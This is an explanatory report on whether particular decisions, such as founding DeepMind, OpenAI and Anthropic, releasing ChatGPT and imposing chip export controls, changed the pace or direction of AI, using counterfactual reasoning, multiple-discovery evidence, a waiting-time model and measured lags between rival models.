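# Did particular decisions change the course of AI? Counterfactual assessments of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ChatGPT and chip export controls

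## Which decisions are in dispute, and what is claimed about them?

People who build or study artificial intelligence disagree about how much a few decisions have affected its history. The decisions they name most often are the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the firing and return of its chief executive Sam Altman a year later, and US limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Some think these decisions changed when powerful AI arrived or what kind of AI it was. Others think competition would have produced much the same results anyway. Both views rely on counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened if an event had gone differently.

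Well-informed people disagree about how much the release of ChatGPT sped up AI. Paul Christiano had led early OpenAI work on a technique behind the chatbot. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) and the discussion beneath it, he guessed that skipping the release would have delayed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, by one to four weeks. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, put the delay closer to 8 to 16 weeks. Critics who also count OpenAI's earlier bets put the effect in years. None of these estimates is based on measurement. Christiano and Habryka differ partly because they imagine different alternatives. Christiano imagines the public discovering the same technology a little later, while Habryka imagines Google and Microsoft without the event that set them racing.

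### The events in order

- 2010: Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London to build AGI, at a time when, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026), no machine could dependably tell cats from dogs. The investor Peter Thiel paid $2.3 million for nearly half the shares, by the account in 虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese history of the company.
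- January 2014: Google bought DeepMind for $650 million. Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Meta, then called Facebook, and the sale helped bring Elon Musk and Sam Altman together, according to Fortune.
- December 2015: Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit. They presented it as an alternative to DeepMind, out of fear that one technology giant would monopolise the most powerful systems, as Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* recounts.
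- May 2020: OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model more than 100 times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2.
- 2021: A group of former OpenAI staff, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic with safety as its declared purpose.
- October 2022: The US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT. It had a million users in five days, Google declared a "code red", and Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI, according to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*.
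- November 2023: OpenAI's board fired Altman and took him back within five days. In between, OpenAI met Anthropic to discuss a merger, as Axios reports from the later court case between Musk and Altman.
- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, and let anyone download it. Ledeatte (2025), in *DeepSeek, ChatGPT and the race towards artificial general intelligence*, expected the added competition to speed up progress at some cost to safety.
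- Late 2026: On 19 November Anthropic became the first major AI lab to sell shares to the public, and it ended the day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, but OpenAI trailed Anthropic in revenue and in a leading ranking of models, as the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *ChatGPT四岁了，OpenAI却迎来最糟糕的一年* (2026).

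### The technology behind the argument

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It is built around a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the network processes a vast body of writing. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. After hundreds of billions of such adjustments, the network can write fluent prose, answer questions and produce computer code, since all of these involve continuing a text well.

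Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common approximation is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out the corrections. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on roughly 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. Only large numbers of specialised chips can do that much arithmetic in a few weeks or months, so this report considers chip export controls alongside decisions such as founding a company.

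Scaling means increasing the size of a model, its data and its compute together. As compute grows, prediction error falls along a smooth curve, with each tenfold increase removing roughly the same fraction of the error. A developer can therefore forecast a large model's error from a series of smaller ones. The curve doesn't show which useful abilities will come with a lower error, and in 2020 many researchers doubted that these would justify the cost. The essayist Gwern, in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, recalls that people scoffed at GPT-3 as a waste because so large a model had made only moderate gains on tests. Training it was a risk, and much of the argument about OpenAI's importance is about who else would have taken that risk.

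A network trained only to predict text does not reliably help users. Given a question, it may produce more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one remedy. Usually, people first write example answers, and the developer trains the network further on those. The network then generates several answers to the same request, and people rank them. The developer uses the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, to estimate which answers people prefer. Finally, reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score, adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model rates highly.

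OpenAI took some years to turn the idea into a product. Christiano says that a first project succeeded in 2017, that a prototype using that year's language models looked too weak to pursue, and that a team started by Geoffrey Irving finished its first version for language models in 2019. How much the technique contributed to ChatGPT is disputed. Habryka called it approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano gave more weight to the chat format, to easy access, and to how little the public had noticed the quality of existing models. Christiano thought training on well-written dialogues alone would have had a very similar effect.

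Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seems to have launched in early 2023 without RLHF, soon gave them a rough test case. It behaved badly enough that Habryka judged it commercially unviable. Others in the discussion blamed poor training, pointing out that it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF had not. The case is weak evidence either way, since the participants were guessing at how Microsoft had trained it. But the dispute matters for the counterfactual because, if Christiano is right, OpenAI's advantage in November 2022 was largely that it was willing to put up a free web page, and a rival could have done the same.

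### Pace and direction

The decisions could have changed the pace of AI, its direction, or both. Pace means when given AI capabilities arrive, and direction means which methods, products, owners, safety practices and countries lead, regardless of timing.

The sale of DeepMind shows how a decision might change the direction of AI without changing its pace. If Hassabis had accepted Meta's higher offer, much the same researchers could have continued much the same work on another rich company's computers. Their results might have come in the same years, but a different firm would have owned them. The sale to Google also helped bring Musk and Altman together. Had Meta bought DeepMind, they would have faced a different opponent, or perhaps none that worried them enough to start a lab.

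A short delay to ChatGPT would have come closer to changing only the pace of AI development. If OpenAI had waited until it released GPT-4 in March 2023, it would have offered the same kind of product, built by the same methods, less than four months later. Christiano has roughly this alternative in mind when he says that the gap between what the models could do and what people believed they could do would have closed by then anyway.

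A single claim often mixes dates with safety practice. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* makes a claim about dates when it says that ChatGPT's release "probably pushed others to deployment", and it notes that Google launched its own chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. The article also addresses safety practice, quoting the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, on a "race to the bottom" in which products appear before anyone fully understands how they behave. Evidence that products appeared earlier would not by itself show that they were less safe than they would have been later.

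Claims about pace are complicated by the field's ability to make up lost time. Christiano argues that holding AI back in one year leads people to underestimate it, so spending starts lower and then jumps when they realise their mistake. The unused capacity that makes such a jump possible, such as cheap chips, is called an overhang. By this argument, a decision could have brought the chatbots of 2023 forward by a year while barely changing the date of AGI. Anyone who says that a decision "sped up AI" therefore needs to specify which capability came sooner and by how much.

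### Structural and contingent explanations

Disagreements over individual events reflect a more general difference in outlook. Christiano told Habryka that the two of them persistently differ in this way, with Christiano tending to think "fundamentals matter more" and Habryka tending to think things are "more contingent and random".

A structural explanation traces an outcome to incentives, prices and the number of competitors. In AI, computing was getting cheaper, researchers had published most of the basic ideas, and several firms had the money and staff to use them and stood to make large profits. On this view, if one lab had not existed, another would have taken the same step soon afterwards. Quartz observes that rivals now match breakthroughs within months and that the lead has changed hands repeatedly. Competition may also have driven decisions that look like free choices. OpenAI released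 ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies, according to reporting that Willison summarises in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*. Christiano argues that the large effects people credit to OpenAI's existence, decisions at Google, Microsoft's money, GPT-3 and ChatGPT add up to far more than the total variation in AI investment to be explained.

An outcome is contingent if a different choice or accident would have changed it. People who see AI's history as contingent reply that incentives affect only those who notice them, and that for long stretches hardly anyone did. In 2010 a company founded to build AGI was an oddity, and Hassabis reached Thiel through a conference on the singularity that 虎嗅网 likens to a religious gathering. In 2020 OpenAI published its evidence for scaling, which every competitor could read, and the common response was scorn.

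Proponents of the contingent case also question how independent the competitors were. The sale of DeepMind helped bring about OpenAI, and OpenAI staff went on to found Anthropic. When Habryka asked who else had built a system for RLHF, he did not seem to count Anthropic, since so many of its people came from OpenAI. DeepMind had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022, but by then Irving had moved there from OpenAI. Five labs with shared origins are weaker evidence of inevitability than five that developed independently, so the contingent case seems stronger here, at least for the years before 2022. After ChatGPT, every large technology company could see what there was to gain, and the structural account becomes much harder to reject.

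Believing that AI is inevitable may intensify the race to build it. Fisher (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argues that people who expect AI to transform society feel pressure to get there first. If so, persuasion helps create the competition that structural explanations take as their starting point. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also rejects technological determinism, because institutions and organised groups have always helped to steer innovation. This suggests that AI's course could have been different, but it is weak evidence that a single founder or product launch could have changed it, since the influences it describes are collective.

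The two kinds of explanation can also both be right about different things. A race to build AGI might have been close to certain by the 2020s, even if who joined it and when it began were not.

### Why the answer matters

Praise and blame depend partly on whether a decision changed the outcome. If someone else would have released a similar chatbot within months, OpenAI deserves less credit for the benefits of chatbots and less blame for the harms, though it is still responsible for how it handled the release. Credit is also hard to divide when people depend on each other. If neither of two founders would have started a company alone, the company would not exist without either of them, so giving each full credit counts it twice.

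Leaders of the labs have an interest in how this dispute is resolved. Weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Hassabis told a journalist "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", as Perrigo (2025) recalls in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. By June 2026 he described "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history and worried about a race to the bottom, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). Altman marked ChatGPT's fourth anniversary by calling for limits on AI capabilities, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Turns 4*. These worries may well be sincere, but an account in which competition leaves everyone no choice also excuses the people who give it, which is a good reason to check it against the record.

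For someone deciding whether to join a lab, the main consideration is replaceability, meaning how likely it is that another person would have done the same work, and how soon. In a rare self-assessment, Christiano makes what he calls a wild guess that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020, though outside the top ten, and that his work sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period. That fits his own figure of "a few days", since three tenths of a percent of three years is a little over three days. Founding a lab differs from joining one because it adds a competitor as well as a workforce. In the economic model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), each additional lab gives all the others a reason to develop faster.

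Governments need to know whether one policy can alter the outcome. In the same model, three racing labs get through the period of fastest AI development in 18 months, while the same labs under a common rule take 69 months. Nobody has observed this gap, and it depends on the model's assumptions, including that racing labs put half their compute into research. Still, the result shows why policy could work even if the structural explanation is right. Under that explanation, restraining a single company will achieve little because its rivals carry on, but changing every competitor's incentives could achieve a great deal. Export controls on chips fall between the two, since they raise the cost of an input that every developer needs, but only for developers in one country.

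## How can a claim about what would have happened be tested?

Nobody can rerun the years since 2015 without OpenAI, so nobody can observe what would have happened. Historians face the same difficulty with every war and election, and some have given up on such questions, which E. H. Carr dismissed as "parlour games". But as Levy (2015) points out in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, anyone who writes that one event caused another usually implies that things would probably have gone differently without it. Because counterfactuals are hard to avoid, political scientists have written rules for judging them. The rules can be used to identify many bad counterfactuals, such as those too vague to be wrong and those that need a long run of luck, but they can't show which counterfactuals are true.

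### Rules for counterfactuals

Later writers have mostly built on the criteria for judging counterfactuals that Tetlock and Belkin list in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (1996). A counterfactual has an antecedent, the change the analyst imagines, and a consequent, the supposed result. In "if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google would have released its chatbot later", the missing launch is the antecedent and Google's delay is the consequent. Tetlock and Belkin want analysts to state both precisely and to pick an antecedent that alters as few well-established facts as possible (the minimal-rewrite rule). The assumptions connecting the two should be compatible with each other and with the antecedent, agree with well-supported theories and statistics, and have implications that analysts can check in the real world.

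Analysts need to be precise about why an event didn't happen, because different reasons can lead to different results. Virmajoki's *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020) gives the example of a breakfast without oatmeal. If nobody went shopping, there is probably no bread either, but if the children finished the oatmeal, the bread is still there. Likewise, OpenAI might have held ChatGPT back because GPT-4 was nearly ready, or because its managers had become frightened of the technology. In the first case the company would have been just as keen to sell chatbots, while in the second it would probably have behaved differently for years.

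The analyst also has to decide what else may change. When asking what would have happened if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, they could assume that GPT-4 still comes out in March 2023, and so measure only the effect of a few months of earlier publicity. If they let that date change, they also count any pressure that ChatGPT's success put on OpenAI to hurry. Virmajoki accepts both kinds of question, provided the analyst says which one they are asking.

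The minimal-rewrite rule limits only the antecedent (the imagined change). The consequent (what follows from it) can be as large as the argument supports. Good antecedents are events that nearly happened. Levy uses the 2000 US presidential election, which a few disputed ballots in Florida could have given to Al Gore instead of George W. Bush. Removing an economic system or a culture is a poor antecedent because it requires changing so much else that nobody can trace the effects.

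In the dispute over AI, structural causes are harder to test than individual decisions. An analyst can easily imagine a founder choosing differently, but can't remove the profit motive or cheap chips without changing much else about the world. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, calls such unrealistic scenarios "miracle" counterfactuals and values them for provoking thought. A structural explanation can still gain support if a plausible change in a leader or a decision turns out not to affect the outcome. For example, the political scientist Frank Harvey concluded that Al Gore would probably have invaded Iraq too if he had been president.

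Some plausible arguments about what would have happened rest on incompatible assumptions. The economic historian Robert Fogel claimed that the United States would have grown almost as fast without railways, partly because someone would have invented the car engine sooner. Jon Elster objected that a country able to build cars could also have built railways. GPT-3 was a large part of the reason people could see by 2021 that scaling worked, so people would make a similar mistake if they argued that, without GPT-3, this knowledge would soon have led Google to build an equivalent.

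Checking the implications takes ordinary historical research. Harvey studied Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the failures of US intelligence. For ChatGPT, researchers would look for evidence of what Google's managers believed before November 2022, which models they had, and what they planned to do with them. Statistics can help when there are many similar events. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken treated the success or failure of assassination attempts as luck, and found that the successful ones affected the chances of war and of institutional change. ChatGPT had only one launch, so nobody can do the same for it. But researchers can check the general claim behind a counterfactual against other cases. For instance, they could test whether companies rush out products after a rival's success by studying cases such as the response to DeepSeek's R1 in 2025.

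Lebow thinks some versions of these rules are too strict. Social scientists agree on few theories, if any, so almost anyone can find one that fits their claim. Changes also rarely stay small. Suppose Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election and so ordered an air strike on the Soviet missiles in Cuba. He would probably also have sent American forces into the Bay of Pigs the year before, and if they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no communist Cuba to receive the missiles.

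A long chain of events is also improbable, even when each step is likely. The claim that there would be no race to build AGI today without OpenAI requires that no other lab scaled up language models, no other company launched a popular chatbot, the large technology firms stayed cautious, and nothing else alarmed them. If each step has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole chain has a 24% chance. This doesn't mean the race was inevitable, because, as Lebow notes, any specific history looks unlikely beforehand, including the one that happened.

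Without a particular event, another trigger can also lead to the same outcome. Some accounts of the Vietnam War treat a 1965 attack on the American base at Pleiku as a cause of US escalation. McGeorge Bundy, then national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon come along. Levy recommends looking for such replacements before crediting any single trigger. If ChatGPT was replaceable in this way, another chatbot would have set off the same rush. Anyone who thinks the launch mattered therefore has to explain why the next chatbot would have come much later or had different effects.

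### Three ways to rewrite OpenAI's history

"OpenAI changed AI" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own rewrite.

The largest antecedent is "no OpenAI", which requires a plausible way to prevent the company's founding in December 2015. Musk might have declined to fund it, for example, or Meta might have bought DeepMind, leaving Musk and Altman less worried about Google. The Meta version changes more of history, since it also gives DeepMind a different owner. In either version, OpenAI's researchers would have worked at Google, at universities or at another start-up, and might have done some of the same things there. Anthropic probably would not exist either. Such consequences would have accumulated over the seven years between OpenAI's founding and ChatGPT's release, so any estimate will be very uncertain.

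"No bet on GPT-3" supposes that OpenAI and its staff stay as they were, but its managers decide in 2019 that a model 100 times larger than GPT-2 isn't worth the money. This is easy to imagine, since many researchers at the time doubted that it was. The question is then who else would have paid for the experiment, and when. One guess for this scenario is that ChatGPT-like systems would have come three to seven years later, although it also assumes that OpenAI didn't invest in RLHF.

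If ChatGPT had not launched that month, little more than a date would have changed, because GPT-4 was already on its way. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks is for the delay to AGI in this scenario. The guess of three to seven years is for the delay to chatbots, so the two figures can both be right. Much of the apparent disagreement about OpenAI comes from comparing such figures as if they were estimates of the same thing.

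### Replaceability and multiple discovery

All three rewrites depend on replaceability. The oldest evidence on this comes from inventors who arrived at the same idea at about the same time. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such inventions. They concluded that inventions are inevitable once the preconditions are in place and don't depend on any one inventor, according to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. Merton (1963), also a sociologist, observed that historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all repeatedly pointed out such coincidences. In 1961 he had made the stronger claim that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, which would mean that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

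Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of coinciding discoveries shows that they happen but not how often. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) tried to estimate how often by starting from a list of about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970. For 105 of them, other people had at least described a workable version or made a serious attempt. For 72, more than one inventor succeeded or nearly did.

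The rates for ordinary research are far lower. In Hagstrom's 1966 survey, 1.2% of academics said someone had already beaten them to their current project, which suggests a risk of about 2.5% over a whole project. Hill and Stein found independent discovery for 2.9% of protein structures. Clancy treats 2–3% as the yearly chance that somebody else will publish a given idea. At that rate, if the first researcher gives up, the chance that nobody publishes the idea in the next 20 years is 54–67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰), compared with 12% if the yearly chance is 10%.

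Clancy and Potter can both be right, because important problems attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that the central body of knowledge would survive the loss of any one researcher, but that many of the smaller ideas that branch off from it would not. The ideas most likely to be lost are those that turn out to be important but don't look it beforehand, because few people are working on them.

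Whether a step in AI would have happened anyway therefore depends heavily on who could see its value beforehand. Founding a company to build AGI looked eccentric in 2010, and scaling looked wasteful to many people in 2020, so both resemble the fragile kind. A chatbot in late 2022 was closer to the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell filed his patent a few hours before Elisha Gray. Potter is less worried about overlooked ideas, because the list of 190 includes discoveries such as electrical induction, whose importance became clear only later, and the rate of multiples is still high. But he didn't separate the two groups, and regards this as weak evidence.

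Multiple discovery is weak evidence of when an invention would otherwise have appeared. British inventors made more than 30 attempts at a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831. Julius Lilienfeld patented a device like the transistor in 1926, more than 20 years before Bell Labs filed its patent, but he almost certainly couldn't have built it with the materials of the time. A decision that brought an invention forward by two decades would have changed a great deal, even if several people invented the same thing independently. Lists of famous inventions also omit ideas that nobody has had yet.

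Independence is also hard to establish. Thomas Hancock developed a process for vulcanising rubber only after studying one of Charles Goodyear's samples. AI labs read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so a rival's similar model may be more imitation than independent invention. Researchers who can't communicate provide a better test. Soviet and American mathematics diverged during the Cold War, and Clancy recounts that the American mathematician Persi Diaconis struggled for 20 years with a problem of a kind that Soviet mathematicians had studied extensively. Even when a field has many talented people, there may be nobody else working on the right problem.

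### A waiting-time model

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how replaceability depends on the number of competitors. Suppose n labs are pursuing the same advance, and each reaches it at a constant rate of r per year, whatever the others do. Their combined rate is nr, so the probability that none has succeeded after t years is e^(−nrt), and the average wait for the first success is 1/(nr) years. With r = 0.2, a lab working alone would take five years on average.

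| Labs | Average wait (years) | Average wait with one lab fewer (years) | Added delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.06 |

Removing one of n labs adds a delay of 1/(n(n − 1)r), which shrinks roughly with the square of the number of labs. Removing one of two labs adds ten times as much delay as removing one of five. If AI had two or three serious contenders in 2015 and many more a decade later, founding a lab could have mattered a great deal at the start of that decade and very little by the end.

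The table describes a lab whose success is still uncertain. If the lab is known to have come first, the expected delay from removing it is longer, because the others would need a further 1/((n − 1)r) years on average, or 1.25 years for a field of five. This is consistent with the table, because a lab with a one-in-five chance of winning causes an expected delay of one fifth of 1.25 years, or 0.25 years. The expected delay therefore depends on whether someone is judging the decision to start a lab, when nobody knew who would win, or what that lab went on to do.

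Labs also have different rates. Suppose one has a rate of 0.6 and four others have rates of 0.1 each. The average wait is still one year, but without the leader it rises to 2.5 years. The estimate for GPT-3 therefore depends on how many competitors would have spent the money, not just on how many there were. Several companies that could afford it might have had rates close to zero.

The least realistic assumption is that the labs don't affect each other. One lab's success can show the others that a method works, alarm them into moving faster, or persuade investors to fund them. Suppose that four labs have rates of 0.2 only because a fifth publishes its results, and that their rates would otherwise be 0.1. Removing the fifth then lengthens the average wait from 1 year to 2.5 years, rather than to the 1.25 years expected if the labs were independent. But labs also compete for staff. If the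 fifth lab's researchers would have joined the other four and raised their rates to 0.25, removing it causes no delay.

This kind of influence also limits what researchers can learn from replication lag, the time between one developer's advance and the first comparable result from another. They can measure these lags, and many recent ones have lasted only months. But a rival that catches up in six months already knows that the advance is possible and often roughly how to achieve it. Without the first success, the rival would probably have taken longer, so a short lag is weak evidence that the first lab was replaceable.

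### Compute-limited and insight-limited progress

The waiting-time model covers a single advance. Whether an early advance also makes later ones come sooner depends on what is limiting the field's progress. In a 2023 online argument about whether OpenAI had done more harm than good, one participant described two extreme possibilities, while admitting that neither was true.

In the compute-limited model, the date of AGI depends only on when the price of computing falls far enough. A lab that spends heavily can build intermediate systems such as GPT-3 earlier, but not AGI. This could even help with safety, since researchers would have longer to study real language models and the public would have more warning.

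In the insight-limited model, the field has to take a series of steps in roughly the same order, whatever the price of computing. These steps include designing the transformer (the type of neural network behind language models), developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and discovering that scaling works. Taking one step early brings forward everything after it. If OpenAI produced a chatbot four years ahead of anyone else, AGI also comes four years sooner, and the interval between the two stays the same. In the compute-limited model, the early chatbot doesn't change when AGI arrives, so the interval grows by four years.

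The compute-limited model depends on an overhang building up while nobody uses the cheaper chips. Suppose the price of computing halves every two years and nobody scales up language models for four years. The first company to try can then buy four times as much computing for the same money, and may skip the models that others would have built in the meantime. The field makes up much of the lost time, though the public sees a sudden jump instead of gradual progress.

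AI development catches up more slowly after a delay if the capacity it needs doesn't keep growing in the meantime. Chip companies invest partly because AI companies buy their products, so chip prices might fall more slowly without those early customers. Engineers learn to manage huge training runs largely by doing them, and data centres take time to build. The more progress depends on chip investment, hands-on experience and construction, the more of the initial delay will remain.

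The person who proposed the two models thought the real world was closer to the insight-limited one. That seems right for the years around GPT-3, when several companies could have paid for the computing but were not convinced it would be worthwhile. Once scaling became common knowledge, the supply of chips probably mattered more. A single model is therefore unlikely to suit both the founding of OpenAI and the export controls of 2022. Virmajoki recommends working out what each rival theory implies instead of settling on one, which here would mean giving a separate answer for each decision under each model.

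### Why effects need not add up to 100%

Effect sizes do not add up to 100% the way variances do. This is a flaw in Christiano's complaint that people's claims about what drove AI investment add up to too much, and he pointed it out to Habryka himself.

Suppose that 100 independent influences each raise or lower AI investment by $10 billion. Their variances add, so the total has a variance of 100 × ($10 billion)² and a standard deviation of $100 billion. Adding the effect sizes directly would give $1,000 billion, because it ignores that increases and decreases partly cancel. Each influence accounts for 1% of the variance, but its effect is a tenth of the standard deviation. Crediting ChatGPT with $10 billion of investment is therefore consistent with 99 other influences having effects of the same size.

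The calculation works only if the influences are independent, and the decisions in AI's history often weren't. GPT-3 led to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT's success encouraged Microsoft to invest. An analyst who credits the same $10 billion to both the launch and Microsoft's decision counts it twice. So Christiano's original complaint still partly applies to lists of linked events.

Separate effects can also add up to less than 100%. If two labs are each about to release a similar chatbot, removing either one changes almost nothing, but removing both causes a long delay. Philosophers would call the chatbot's arrival overdetermined, because either lab was enough to bring it about. A series of such results would not show that human decisions had no influence on AI. To test that, an analyst has to remove decisions in groups as well as one at a time.

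### Hindsight and interested witnesses

People who know how something turned out find it hard to remember how uncertain it once looked. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in experiments in the 1970s. Experts are prone to it too, and many came to describe the end of the Cold War as almost inevitable although their theories had not predicted it. In AI, the bias makes scaling now look like an obvious step that anybody would have taken, so structural explanations seem more convincing.

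Thinking about alternatives reduces the bias but can also make people too ready to believe vivid stories. Tetlock and Lebow asked foreign policy experts how inevitable the course of the Cuban missile crisis had been. Experts who read about three points where events could have turned out differently judged it less inevitable, and those who also read arguments for each alternative judged it even less so. In an experiment by Ross and colleagues, people who read invented accounts of what patients did after therapy rated those outcomes as more likely, even after learning that the accounts were hypothetical. A detailed story of a world without OpenAI may persuade readers in the same way, regardless of the evidence for it.

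Experts also judge counterfactuals in ways that protect their theories. In a survey of international relations specialists, those most committed to general theories were the most dismissive of plausible counterfactuals and the most likely to suggest later events that would have put history back on course. Such events might well have occurred, but anyone who proposes them should have to show that they were likely, just as anyone who credits a founder should have to show that nobody else was ready to act.

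The people who know most about these decisions usually have something to gain from a particular account of them. After the Cuban missile crisis, former Kennedy officials maintained that Nikita Khrushchev would never have sent missiles to Cuba if Kennedy had looked tougher beforehand. Evidence that came out in the Gorbachev era indicated instead that Khrushchev sent them secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and expected an invasion. By then the officials' mistaken account had become conventional wisdom and, according to Lebow, had helped to shape the decision to intervene in Vietnam.

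AI founders can excuse themselves by pointing to competition, but they also have a reason to exaggerate their own importance, because investors like to hear that nobody else would have dared. Christiano's low estimates concern technology he helped develop, so they are better judged by his arguments than by his standing. Gwern's account of the scorn that met GPT-3 is also a recollection, written after the model had succeeded. Budgets, emails and forecasts from before the outcome was known deserve more weight than either man's memory, although they can also mislead, because companies write them partly to persuade.

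## How long do rivals take to match an AI advance?

Release dates are harder to embellish than memories, so the time rivals take to match an advance is some of the better evidence on whether a lab was replaceable. Rivals took between seven months and two years to match GPT-3, depending on what counts as a match. In 2026 they have often matched new advances in two to six months. But in almost all of these cases, the rival had seen the advance before matching it.

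### From GPT-3 to the models of 2026

Ben Cottier traced how other developers caught up with GPT-3 in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022). He studied nine language models, including GPT-3 itself, and consulted about 30 experts. For each model he estimated when the developer finished it, what the computing cost and how many people worked on it. He counted a model as a replication only if it shared the original's design and scored within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks (standard tests).

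By December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, DeepMind had trained a better model called Gopher. It didn't publish Gopher for another year, so the gap would have looked like 19 months to outsiders. Meta produced the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, OPT-175B, after 23 months, and it scored about 2% lower on average. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could also have published GPT-3 four months earlier than it did. Counting from then, DeepMind took 11 months to train Gopher.

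For most developers, the main obstacle to matching GPT-3 was computing power, followed by expertise. Cottier estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including trial runs, with a plausible range of $15 million to $130 million. Meta spent about $6 million on a similar model two years later, partly because its chips were up to six times as efficient. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers. Cottier thinks they were held up only because they hadn't realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably models would improve with size.

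Later lags have mostly been shorter, but researchers have measured them in different ways. The evidence that Google matched GPT-4 comes from Google's own published scores. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies chips and AI, compared GPT-4o with the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 by averaging four test scores. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index designed for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters (weights) anyone can download, he measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well to the day the open model's weights became public. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number.

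| Advance | Comparable result | What counts as comparable | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | DeepMind's Gopher, trained by December 2020 | Better performance overall (Cottier) | 7 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Meta's OPT-175B, May 2022 | Same design, scores within about 2% (Cottier) | 23 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Google's Gemini Ultra, announced December 2023 | Google's published test scores | 9 months |
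| GPT-4o, May 2024 | DeepSeek V3, December 2024 | Average of four tests, 95.5 against 94.1 (SemiAnalysis) | 7 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Score on a long-run index (Raschka) | 130 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Google's Gemini 4 Argon, by 23 October 2026 | Same score on Epoch's index (Mantell and Stewart) | At most 52 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Score on a long-run index (Raschka) | 64 days |

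Reasoning models work through a problem before answering. The first prominent one was OpenAI's o1, and the lag before rivals matched it depends on which version of o1 is counted. Raschka's 130 days for DeepSeek's R1 run from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. OpenAI released the full version that December, only 46 days before R1.

Raschka's method can also make a lag look too short. He puts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B just 71 days behind the closed models when it came out in July 2024, but SemiAnalysis found that it had only just caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was more than a year old. OpenAI had released GPT-4o 71 days before Llama. If Llama was only slightly better than every model released before GPT-4o, the method still counts its lag from GPT-4o's release, however much better GPT-4o was. Raschka's chart also begins in the month GPT-4o came out, so it may miss an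 earlier match.

### The gap between open and closed models

On 3 December 2026 the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's index. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. That gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

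The gap between open and closed models has not been closing steadily. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months on Epoch's index since January 2026, up from three months in an October 2025 analysis. Dborin, in *Prediction*, examined how long open models had taken to catch up and forecast that one would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a gap of three months on that day. According to the newsletter Interconnects, the gap persists partly because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

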